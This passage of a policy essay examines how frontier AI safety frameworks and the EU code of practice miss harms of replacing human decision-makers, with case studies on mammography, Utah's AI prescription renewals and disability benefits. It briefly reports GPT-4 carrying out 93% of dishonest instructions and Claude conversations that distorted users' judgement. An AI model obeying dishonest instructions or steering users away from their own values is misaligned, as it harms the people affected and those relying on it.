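|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that automates AI research or acts against its developers' intentions |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; AI that automates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself |

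None of these thresholds concerns replacing people in ordinary decisions, although two of Anthropic's do mention replacing people. A model would reach one of these, the threshold for automated research, if it could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The worry is that AI would then improve dangerously fast. Anthropic does not list the researchers' loss of skill or judgement as part of the threshold.

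The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is more relevant. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic presents the scarcity of this expertise as the main barrier to these weapons. But a team would also struggle to find a specialist willing to help, just as a dishonest manager may struggle to find five employees who will all join a fraud. So Anthropic already guards against one harm of removing people, in a case where that harm could be catastrophic.

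OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track explain why less dramatic cases are missing. A risk has to meet all five. Suppose a welfare department ran a scheme like Robodebt with a language model in place of the original software:

| Criterion | Would the scheme meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: advanced AI could cause severe harm by an identifiable route | Probably not, although a route to lesser harm is easy to identify |
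| Measurable: capability tests closely track the potential for harm | No, because the harm depends on the rule the department tells the model to apply |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, the A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts is more than a hundred times too small |
| Net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not do it | No, the Australian government did it with simpler software |
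| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it | Partly, since the government could repay the money but could not undo the deaths |

Lost skill would fit the criteria little better, because it builds up over years and practice can probably restore it. A slow loss could still meet the last criterion if it were irreversible, but it would also have to be severe and new, and capability tests would have to track it.

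All three companies acknowledge these limits. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic leaves concerns short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's other responsibility practices.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for deployment. The stated reason is that such a model should not be able to contribute much to the severe scenarios the framework covers. A hospital that took this rule as general approval would be misreading it, because the rule addresses only the risk of those scenarios.

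### Does the EU's code of practice fill the gap?

According to European Parliament Research, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk whichever model it runs on. The model's developer has separate duties, which are heavier if the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk".

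Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help meet those duties. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", so it does not cover what the maker of the recruitment software should test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

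They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the types they should consider, including risks to fundamental rights and to societal well-being. The code therefore covers more than the company frameworks do. A developer could decide that thousands of employers rejecting the same applicants is a systemic risk to fundamental rights, and then assess it. But that decision is left to the developer, which has no commercial reason to look for such a risk.

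The EU's compulsory list probably has more influence. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation and the other three risks on the EU's list. If the EU added the loss of human decision-makers as a fifth risk, developers who follow the code would presumably assess that too.

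For now, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, as following official standards does, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

### Why would a capability test miss these harms?

The case against relying on capability evaluations can be put as an argument:

1. A capability evaluation tests a model, but the harms of removing people arise in a process that also includes staff, rules and the people affected.
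2. To detect these harms, an evaluator has to compare the automated process with the human-run process it replaces.
3. Some of the harms take years to appear, whereas companies run most capability evaluations before or soon after release.
4. Others appear only when one model replaces many separate decision-makers.
5. So a model can pass every capability evaluation and still cause these harms.

Robodebt supports the claim that the process is what matters. Its computer would have passed an arithmetic test, but the harm came from the formula and the officials who kept using it.

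Companies do make some comparisons like those the argument calls for. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. So developers know how to measure a model against an alternative, but these frameworks compare it with an attacker who lacks the model, not with the clerks it might replace.

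Comparing a model's score with a human's on the same questions is not enough either, because clerks do more than answer questions. A clerk who notices that a deadline is unreasonable gets no credit for it in a test made up of separate claims.

The point about time is mostly right. Google DeepMind monitors its models after release to learn about incidents in the risk areas it has listed, but those areas do not include a radiologist's gradual loss of skill.

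Testing models can reveal part of the risk that arises when many decision-makers use them. Kim and colleagues detected shared mistakes from language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, without involving any employers or applicants. A developer could run the same comparison on a new model in an afternoon, but would still not know how many applicants would be shut out of every job, because that depends on which employers use which models.

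Passing a capability evaluation does not rule out the harms of removing people, but that is not evidence that the harms will occur. An agency might automate a task and find that its staff had no rare skills to lose and that nobody missed talking to them.

### Which losses could an evaluation detect?

No single method of evaluation would detect everything an organisation can lose when it removes people:

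| What people contribute | Tests on the model alone | Studies with users | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | No | Early signs | Yes, if employers test staff without the model |
| Refusing wrongful instructions | Partly | Yes, if people get the same instructions | Only if someone discovers the wrongdoing |
| Variety of judgement | Partly, as errors that models share | Partly | Yes, with data from many organisations |
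| Explaining and correcting decisions | Partly, as the quality of explanations | Partly | Yes, through appeals and audits |
| Listening and making exceptions | Exceptions only | Yes | Partly, through complaints |

Refusal is the easiest to test before release. Developers routinely test whether their models refuse harmful requests, and the die-roll experiments could have measured GPT-4's 93% compliance with dishonest instructions without human participants. But an employer needs the figure for people, 42%, to see what it loses by replacing its staff. If a developer cut the model's rate from 93% to 60%, it could truthfully report a safer model, but a company that replaced its clerks with that model would still face fewer refusals than before.

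Tests on a model cannot detect whether people have lost skill. A study with users can detect early signs, as the experiment with programmers did, but to learn whether the loss lasts, someone has to keep testing staff without the model for years. The Polish colonoscopy study was possible only because the doctors still worked without AI on some days. A hospital that had dismissed its doctors would have nobody to test and would discover the loss only when it needed them back.

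Monitoring also detects harm only after people have suffered it. That is tolerable when the harm is a slow loss of skill that an employer can reverse, but much worse when an agency wrongly finds people guilty of fraud, because it may have taken money from thousands of people's wages before anyone studies the appeals.

### Testing above the level of the model

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a wider scheme in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They divide safety evaluation into three layers:

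- Capability: what the model and its technical components do in isolation.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use the system.
- Systemic impact: what the system does to society, the economy and the environment once many people use it.

A capability test of a model that decides benefit claims would check whether it calculates payments correctly. Researchers studying human interaction would ask whether officials notice the model's errors and whether claimants understand its refusals. Researchers studying systemic impact would ask whether anyone still knows how to assess a claim by hand, and whether the same families are losing several kinds of support at once.

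Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed existing safety evaluations and found that the great majority belonged to the capability layer. Such counts depend on how one defines the layers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, associate the human interaction layer with research on bias, fairness and interpretability. Researchers can test a model for bias without involving users, so counting such tests in that layer would make it look better studied than it is. Xu and colleagues say that some systemic effects, such as political polarisation or a change in public trust, appear only at scale.

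The imbalance seems to have persisted. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) find that safety evaluation still rests on three main methods: fixed sets of test questions, human ratings of a model's output, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. People take part in the last two, but they are judging or attacking the model rather than using it to do their work.

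### Can studies with people close the gap?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model. A researcher would give the same task to people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. The uplift ratio is then

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people alone

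A ratio of 5 means that people score five times as high on the harmful task with the model as without it. If people score zero alone but above zero with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new threat. They also define a synergy ratio, *S*, which divides the score of people with the model by the score of either people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher.

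The same design works for harmless tasks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's answers first had an uplift of 85/75, or about 1.13, and a synergy of 85/87, or about 0.98. A hospital that looked only at these ratios might conclude that it didn't need the physicians.

The ratios include only what the researcher scores, which here was diagnostic reasoning on written cases. To study what a hospital loses by removing its physicians, researchers would have to score other outcomes under both arrangements, such as how long a wrong diagnosis goes uncorrected or how well the remaining doctors cope when the system fails. The design allows this, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues are concerned with a different danger, that a person will use the model to do harm.

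Their advice on statistics is just as useful for ordinary decisions. Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Instead, they say researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would be tolerable, then show that the true effect lies within that limit. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial would probably fail this test, because its margin of error for experienced doctors included a fall of about five percentage points.

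Studies with people are expensive, and even research on weapons has too few good ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found small samples, missing control groups and methods too inconsistent to compare. Since a large study can take months and new models appear much faster, they suggest using older studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This method would be less reliable for predicting lost skill, which depends on how an employer organises the work as well as on how good the model is.

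Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a broader complaint. They argue that benchmarks which pit a model alone against people alone treat replacement as the goal, and so steer developers towards replacing people. They would keep these benchmarks but add tests of people and models working together. Such tests would score the quality of the joint work and how well the two communicate, along with effects on the person, including how much they learn and whether they feel in control. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers:

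1. Tests of the model alone, to screen basic capability cheaply.
2. Tests with simulated users, to improve the design quickly.
3. Tests with real participants, for systems close to deployment.

Benchmarks plausibly steer developers, but their effect is hard to isolate because employers would pay for cheaper labour whatever the benchmarks measured. Kulveit and colleagues have better evidence that testing a model alone can mislead. They cite research by Bansal and others in which making a model as accurate as possible on its own could make it less useful when paired with a person, because people struggled to predict how the more complex model would behave.

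Testing with people is difficult because researchers need ethical approval, participants and time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that research groups could share platforms for testing and recruitment, and use simulated users in the early rounds. They concede that today's simulations probably understate people's biases, fatigue and emotions. That makes simulated users especially poor for testing oversight, because reviewers become careless mainly through tiredness and automation bias.

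Tests of teamwork are also hard to apply to full automation. Where a model outperforms a person, the pair often does worse than the model alone, so a team test may strengthen the case for removing the person. Once the person is gone, there seems to be no team left to test. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this with the example of driverless cars. The car needs thorough tests by itself, but other drivers share the road and operators monitor the fleet, so people remain part of the system. By the same reasoning, an automated benefits office still includes claimants and the officials who hear appeals, and evaluators could study how they fare.

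In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University start with workplace uses of AI. They asked experts in financial services to describe uses on a worksheet covering the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the likely positive and negative effects, and the measures of success. With a language model's help and human checks at each stage, they turned six uses into 107 detailed scenarios for testing.

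One of the uses is drafting credit memos, which banks write when they consider a loan. The bank's analyst uses the software directly, and under the worksheet's entry for indirect users, evaluators can list the borrower, whom a capability evaluation would ignore. Choong and colleagues have prepared scenarios but have not yet tested systems with them. To tell what the software had changed, a bank that ran the tests would also need to know how well its analysts wrote memos before using it. One evaluation can combine several methods, as NIST's ARIA programme did by testing models directly, red-teaming them and studying them in the field.

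### What can developers learn from real conversations?

Developers have evidence that nobody else has, in their records of how people use their models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of disempowerment. The paper uses that term for conversations that might leave a user with a distorted view of reality, with value judgements that were not really the user's own, or acting against the user's own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote an entire personal message about a sensitive matter and the user appeared to send it word for word.

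Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Even a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean nearly 100,000 severe cases in 100 million conversations. The problem became more common over the period studied. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction could mistake the harm for success.

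The study shows that a developer can look for gradual harms that no capability threshold covers. It detects only potential harm, because a transcript does not show what the user did next or whether they regretted it. It also covers only people who choose to hand over their own judgement. If a bank uses Claude to help reject someone's loan application, that person never has a conversation with Claude and so would not appear in the data.

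Usage data can also show how much work people are handing over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which classified 52% of tasks as augmenting a person in 2026, up from 47% in 2025. This is mildly reassuring about replacement, but the figure does not measure whether people still exercise judgement, since a lawyer who approves every draft without reading it might count as augmented.

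### Are the tests at fault, or the way people use them?

Developers can fairly reply that they built these evaluations to detect other dangers. Nobody should expect a test of weapons knowledge to show whether people claiming benefits can get a decision explained, and a company that moved effort from pandemic work to studying benefit offices might make the world less safe. The frameworks state their scope clearly enough not to mislead a careful reader.

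Studies of harmful uplift do include people, and Kulveit and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as "in essence" tests of a person and an AI together. But the participants stand in for attackers, and the researchers measure what they gain from the AI. No participant represents the official who has lost practice or the applicant whom every employer has rejected.

Critics sometimes undervalue tests of reliability. A department needs an estimate of the model's error rate to work out whether reviewers would help, and a capability evaluation on realistic cases can provide one. For a task such as sorting scanned documents, that evaluation may be nearly all anyone needs to make the decision.

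Sector regulators are better placed than developers to study most of the remaining harms. A company that sells one model to airlines, hospitals and welfare offices cannot investigate what happens in all of them, while a health regulator can require hospitals to report on doctors' unaided performance. But few regulators have done so. Medical device regulators do not ask whether clinicians will lose skills, and the criteria for adding uses to the EU's high-risk list do not cover this either. Regulators may also miss shared errors, because one that checks a single employer or product at a time will not notice that the same people are failing everywhere. A developer whose model serves many employers might notice, if its contracts and privacy law allowed it to look.

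The frameworks systematically omit the harms of removing people because companies design them to address catastrophic risks that a model's capabilities make possible. More tests of the same type would not reveal these harms. Most of the harms depend on how an organisation uses a model, and some would be just as bad with a weaker model.

The main mistake is treating the tests as sufficient, which becomes riskier as governments base laws on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers had good reason to start there, and the EU regulates high-risk uses separately. But a place without such rules could require extensive safety testing of models and still have nobody checking what happens when an agency replaces its staff with a model. It is unclear how often employers and public bodies make the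 same mistake when buying models, because there is little research on how they read developers' safety reports.

Developers could still improve the tests with little extra work. Those who already measure how often a model carries out dishonest instructions could publish the rate for people given the same instructions. They could also report how often a new model makes the same errors as its main competitors. An employer about to replace forty recruiters would learn more from those two figures than from the model's score on a cybersecurity test.

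## What do the frameworks say about the same three tasks?

An employer deciding whether to replace people with a model needs more than the developer's test scores. Philosophers, human factors engineers, medical device regulators and drafters of AI laws each offer a framework for this decision. Reading screening mammograms, renewing repeat prescriptions and refusing a disability benefit are useful tasks for comparing these frameworks because machines have a strong record on mammograms, a short one on renewals and hardly any on disability claims.

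### Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of them in most cases. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them.

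*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Its main focus is interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
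| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

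News outlets such as ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, or ever. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI saves radiologists time than that it reduces deaths.

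At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test AI reading alone. The closest evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues at a Stockholm hospital, in which two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The AI flagged 246 of the cancers the study found, and the two radiologists flagged 250. But radiologists discussed every flagged case before recalling anyone, and the study could not count cancers that all three readers had missed. Vara's software may report normal screens without a radiologist, which neither study tested.

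Few philosophers would object in principle to a machine reading mammograms. A woman who has one wants to know whether she has cancer, and a radiologist she never meets gives her no company or comfort. People should still decide how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found, and a patient may well want a person to tell her bad news. If AI alone found more cancers, insisting on a radiologist would harm the women whose cancers the radiologist missed.

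A human factors engineer would like the division of work in MASAI, because the software analyses and sorts the images while a radiologist decides whom to recall. Software that clears scans by itself also decides, and experiments suggest that people lose the most awareness and skill when software takes over that step. Radiologists who no longer see ordinary healthy breasts may become worse at judging the difficult cases that still reach them.

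A medical device regulator would put the same software in different categories depending on how it is used. IMDRF's skin cancer examples suggest that software that sorts and marks mammograms would be in category III, and software that clears them on its own would be in category IV. Category IV software is not ruled out, but it needs stronger evidence, which should include data on interval cancers.

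The EU's AI Act permits both versions but treats them as high-risk, because a notified body has to assess them as medical devices. Data protection law could be a greater obstacle to AI reading scans alone. That depends on whether clearing a scan counts as a decision that significantly affects the woman, which seems likely when the scan shows a cancer and doubtful when it does not.

### Renewing prescriptions without a clinician

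Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI agent made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The pilot started with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and, as Medical Economics (2026) reports, drugs that require regular lab tests. The agent can renew a clinician's earlier prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start or change a treatment.

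The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the contract. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The agent checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses. It either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal, and can refer it to a physician if they have doubts.

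Human review becomes lighter in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

A physician can stop a bad renewal only in the first phase, because in the second the patient may already be taking the medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, so the company's plans may have changed.

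The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the agent recommended renewing 720, and the first physician to review them agreed with about 655. A second physician reviewed the other 65 and accepted all but about 22. The agent passed the remaining 280 requests to a physician, and physicians considered about 87 of these referrals overly cautious.

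These figures are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer would not know about it. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides add that the state has started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

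According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A small pilot provides little evidence about rare harms. Even if 250 patients were treated without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400.

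The licensing board learned of the pilot only once it was running, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right, since the board is describing good practice and the company is describing common practice. An agent that asks about side effects may be more careful than a clinician who glances at a request and signs, but it may miss a good deal that a clinician would notice in a proper appointment.

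The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reply for the first phase, but it does not address the phases that worry the board most. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Renewing a routine prescription is not a grave moral choice, so ethicists have little reason to reserve it for people. They would want patients to have a real option to see a doctor, and they would want someone to be accountable for mistakes. The agreement provides for both, since it leaves patients free to sue. Refusing to automate can also harm patients, who may miss doses if they run out of tablets and cannot get an appointment.

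Human factors engineers would be more hesitant. When the agent approves a renewal, it gathers the information, analyses it, makes the choice and sends the prescription. Renewals are rarely urgent, so whether Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would accept this depends on how much harm the drug could do. Engineers would also ask what information the agent can see. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and the slides list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

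Under IMDRF's matrix, software that renews a blood-pressure drug counts as treating the patient. Long-term illness is usually classed as a serious situation, but the agent could fall in category IV once physicians stop reviewing its decisions, because patients use it themselves. The exemption in American device law for advice to professionals would not cover the agent, because it deals with patients directly. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard the agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

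American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, though Utah has made an exception. In the EU, the agent would very probably be classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, but its makers could sell it if they met the requirements. The strictest rule here is therefore an old licensing law rather than an AI law.

### Refusing a disability benefit

No trial like MASAI appears to exist for disability benefits. One such benefit, Britain's Personal Independence Payment, supports people whose condition makes daily life or getting around difficult. An assessor scores the claimant on twelve activities. For preparing food, a person who needs prompting gets two points, one who needs supervision or help gets four, and one who cannot do it at all gets eight. A claimant needs at least eight points for either daily living or mobility to receive anything.

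A computer can add up the points, but it is much harder to decide how many to give someone with multiple sclerosis who can cook on some days, slowly, and is exhausted afterwards. Under the rules, people count as able to do an activity only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they need to and in a reasonable time, and each of those conditions requires judgement.

It is also hard to tell whether a decision was right. In recent years, tribunals have overturned roughly two thirds of the decisions that reached a hearing. That share can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often bring new evidence. But a model that matched officials' past decisions almost perfectly could still refuse many people whom a tribunal would have supported.

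Several objections of principle apply here. A refused claimant may want an explanation, and a chance to describe a bad day to someone who can imagine having one. Officials can become disabled, so they satisfy role-reversibility better than an immigration judge does. Yet a claimant might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a sympathetic official who awards the wrong number of points, and Huq's argument for a well-calibrated machine decision supports that preference. There is a strong ethical case for giving claimants a person who will listen and can change the outcome, and a weaker one for having a person make every decision.

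A human factors engineer would let software collect medical letters and arrange them by activity, then have an official choose the points. There is no emergency to justify automating the choice. As with the intensive care nurse, though, this method keeps the official only as long as this improves the results.

Medical device rules do not cover benefit claims. A regulator applying their logic would ask for strong evidence before allowing software to refuse claims alone, because a refusal takes effect at once and can leave someone unable to pay for care. In the trial of the eye-disease system, a reading centre provided the correct answers. The nearest equivalent for benefit claims would be a panel of experienced tribunal members who assessed the same claimants independently, and they would sometimes disagree.

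AI and data protection laws are strictest on this task. The EU classifies using AI to evaluate eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. European data protection law also restricts refusals made by software alone, and Canada's directive would leave a decision with such lasting effects to a person.

### Why do the verdicts differ?

| Framework | Reading mammograms | Renewing prescriptions | Refusing a disability benefit |
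|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | AI may read alone if it does so better; people set the threshold for recall | AI may renew if patients can choose a doctor | A person should hear the claimant and answer for the refusal |
| Function allocation | AI analyses and sorts, a radiologist decides | AI gathers and checks; it approves alone only where little is at stake | AI organises the evidence, an official decides |
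| Medical classification | AI may read alone, given strong evidence | AI may renew alone, given strong evidence | Not covered; the same logic would allow it, given strong evidence |
| AI and related laws | High-risk but allowed in the EU | Reserved for professionals in the US, with an exception in Utah; high-risk but allowed in the EU | High-risk in the EU; a person must often decide or be available |

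The largest disagreement about mammograms is between philosophers, who would let an accurate machine read them alone, and human factors engineers, who would keep a radiologist. The engineers assume that the machine will fail one day, and they want a radiologist who has stayed in practice to take over. Philosophers who imagine a machine that makes no errors see no need for a backup.

Lawmakers and philosophers restrict AI more in refusing disability benefits than in detecting cancer, even though missing a cancer is usually worse than wrongly refusing a payment, which the government can backdate. Device regulators grade a task by how much harm an error would do, and by that standard alone, refusing benefits would be the safer task to automate. Lawmakers and philosophers also ask whether the claimant can contest the decision and whether the state owes its citizens a hearing, and neither question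 applies to finding a tumour.

The dispute over prescriptions is more about facts. The licensing board and Doctronic both want patients to be safe, but they disagree about how careful clinicians are today and how much an online questionnaire misses. Better studies could settle most of that disagreement, though they couldn't settle whether a claimant deserves to be heard.

### Can a general scheme conclude that a task should stay with people?

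HAIF and *Intelligent AI Delegation*, both published in 2026, offer general ways to decide which tasks to hand over to AI. HAIF's matrix assigns each task a tier of autonomy. At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it. At Tier 3, people check a sample, and at Tier 4, they mostly deal with exceptions. Teams do not use AI at all for "AI-restricted" tasks.

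The ratings below are debatable, but they show how the matrix works:

| Task | Well defined? | Easy to check? | Cost of error | AI's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | High | Medium, since missed cancers take time to appear | High | Established | Tier 1 |
| Renewing a low-risk drug | High | High | Medium | Unproven at first, established later | Tier 1 as a pilot, then Tier 2 |
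| Refusing a disability benefit | Low | Low | High | Unproven | AI-restricted |

The result for mammograms is close to what MASAI's radiologists did. For prescriptions, the matrix roughly matches Utah's phases. If the agent's record became "mature", renewals would rise to Tier 3, where *HAIF* recommends that teams without past data start by checking 20% of the output, compared with 5–10% in Utah's third phase.

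HAIF also makes it slow to promote an AI system and easy to demote one. A system needs at least five cycles of acceptable work, with no critical errors, to move from Tier 2 to Tier 3, but any member of the team can lower its tier immediately. A second Utah pilot has a similar safeguard. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla Health's AI will issue first prescriptions for acne. It can move to a phase with less review only if physicians agree with it 95% of the time, no patient suffers a serious adverse event and the state approves in writing. Doctronic's 91% agreement on first review would miss that target, although its 97% after a second review would meet it.

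Under the matrix, an unproven system is AI-restricted when errors would have severe consequences, and it can improve its rating only through work at lower tiers. A team that followed this literally could never start using such a system for dangerous tasks. The HAIF rating also depends on how the AI has performed for the team itself, so a hospital that had never used MASAI's software might have to treat it as unproven despite a trial with more than 100,000 women. Utah avoided this problem by having a physician approve every renewal before it took effect.

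The matrix never classifies a task as AI-restricted if the task is well defined and easy to check and AI does it well. It puts such a task in Tier 2 when errors have serious consequences and in Tier 4 when the consequences are minor. Tier 2 rules out full automation but still allows AI to do the work.

Suppose a town holds an annual memorial service at which someone reads out the names of residents who died in a war. The task is well defined, anyone with the list can check it, a speech program would do it without error, and a mistake would require little more than an apology. It therefore belongs in Tier 4, although many families would find a synthetic voice insulting. A team could still choose to mark the task AI-restricted, but HAIF gives only two reasons for doing so, severe consequences and the need to stay in practice, and neither applies here.

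The matrix keeps refusals of disability benefits with people because the task is poorly defined and hard to check. If the government replaced its twelve activities with a blood test, the task would become well defined and easy to check. An AI with a mature record would then qualify for Tier 2, even though a refused claimant might still want to be heard. HAIF requires a named person to answer for every output at every tier, but that person can accept responsibility without ever speaking to the claimant.

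*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a task by eleven characteristics instead of placing it in a matrix. They include how critical, uncertain, reversible and subjective the task is, and how much sensitive background information it requires. Renewing a prescription is moderately critical and hard to reverse once the patient has taken the tablets, but not very subjective. Reading a mammogram is more critical, and the harm from a missed cancer may become impossible to reverse. Refusing a benefit is partly reversible, because the government can pay the money later, but it is much more subjective and requires sensitive information about the claimant's life.

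These characteristics determine how closely to supervise the work and what permissions to give. Subjective tasks, for instance, typically need a person to specify what counts as success. The scheme sets no scores or thresholds, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a task should stay with people. The delegator can mark particular steps for people, and a task's "constraints" include ethical and legal limits, but somebody must already have decided that a limit applies. In the memorial example, the town could enter "a person must read the names" as a constraint, but the scheme would not help it decide whether to require that.

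One of its rules could also do harm if an agency applied it carelessly to benefit claims. Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over work only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing it into smaller parts. An official could divide "can this person cook?" into whether they own a cooker, can lift a pan and can read a label. Like Robodebt's averaging, these parts are easy to check, but together they miss the exhaustion that follows cooking.

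Both schemes are useful for managing work that someone has already decided to delegate. In both, the reasons for caution are errors, the difficulty of finding them and, to a lesser extent, the loss of skill. Applying either scheme to a task therefore cannot show that delegating it is wrong in principle. An organisation that uses them should first ask whether anyone is owed a person's attention or judgement, and use the tiers only if no one is.

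### What lies between full automation and none?

Most of these disagreements become smaller if an organisation hands over only part of a task, most simply by automating one stage. Software can sort mammograms, check a patient's medicines for dangerous combinations or assemble the medical letters in a benefit claim. This suits benefit claims particularly well, because the official still reads the claimant's own words. But the official should be able to open the original letters, in case the software's summary leaves out the claimant's bad days.

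Another option, which Canada has used for visitor visas, is to let software approve requests but never refuse them. Suppose 100,000 people claim a disability benefit and half are entitled to it. Software grants the 30,000 clearest claims, 300 of them wrongly, and officials decide the rest. The officials have over 40% more time for each claim, but only 29% of the claims they now see are justified, down from 50%, so they may become too suspicious. The agency can counter this by also sending them some of the clear claims. It should also avoid demanding money back from people who answered honestly, or the software's mistakes will leave them in debt.

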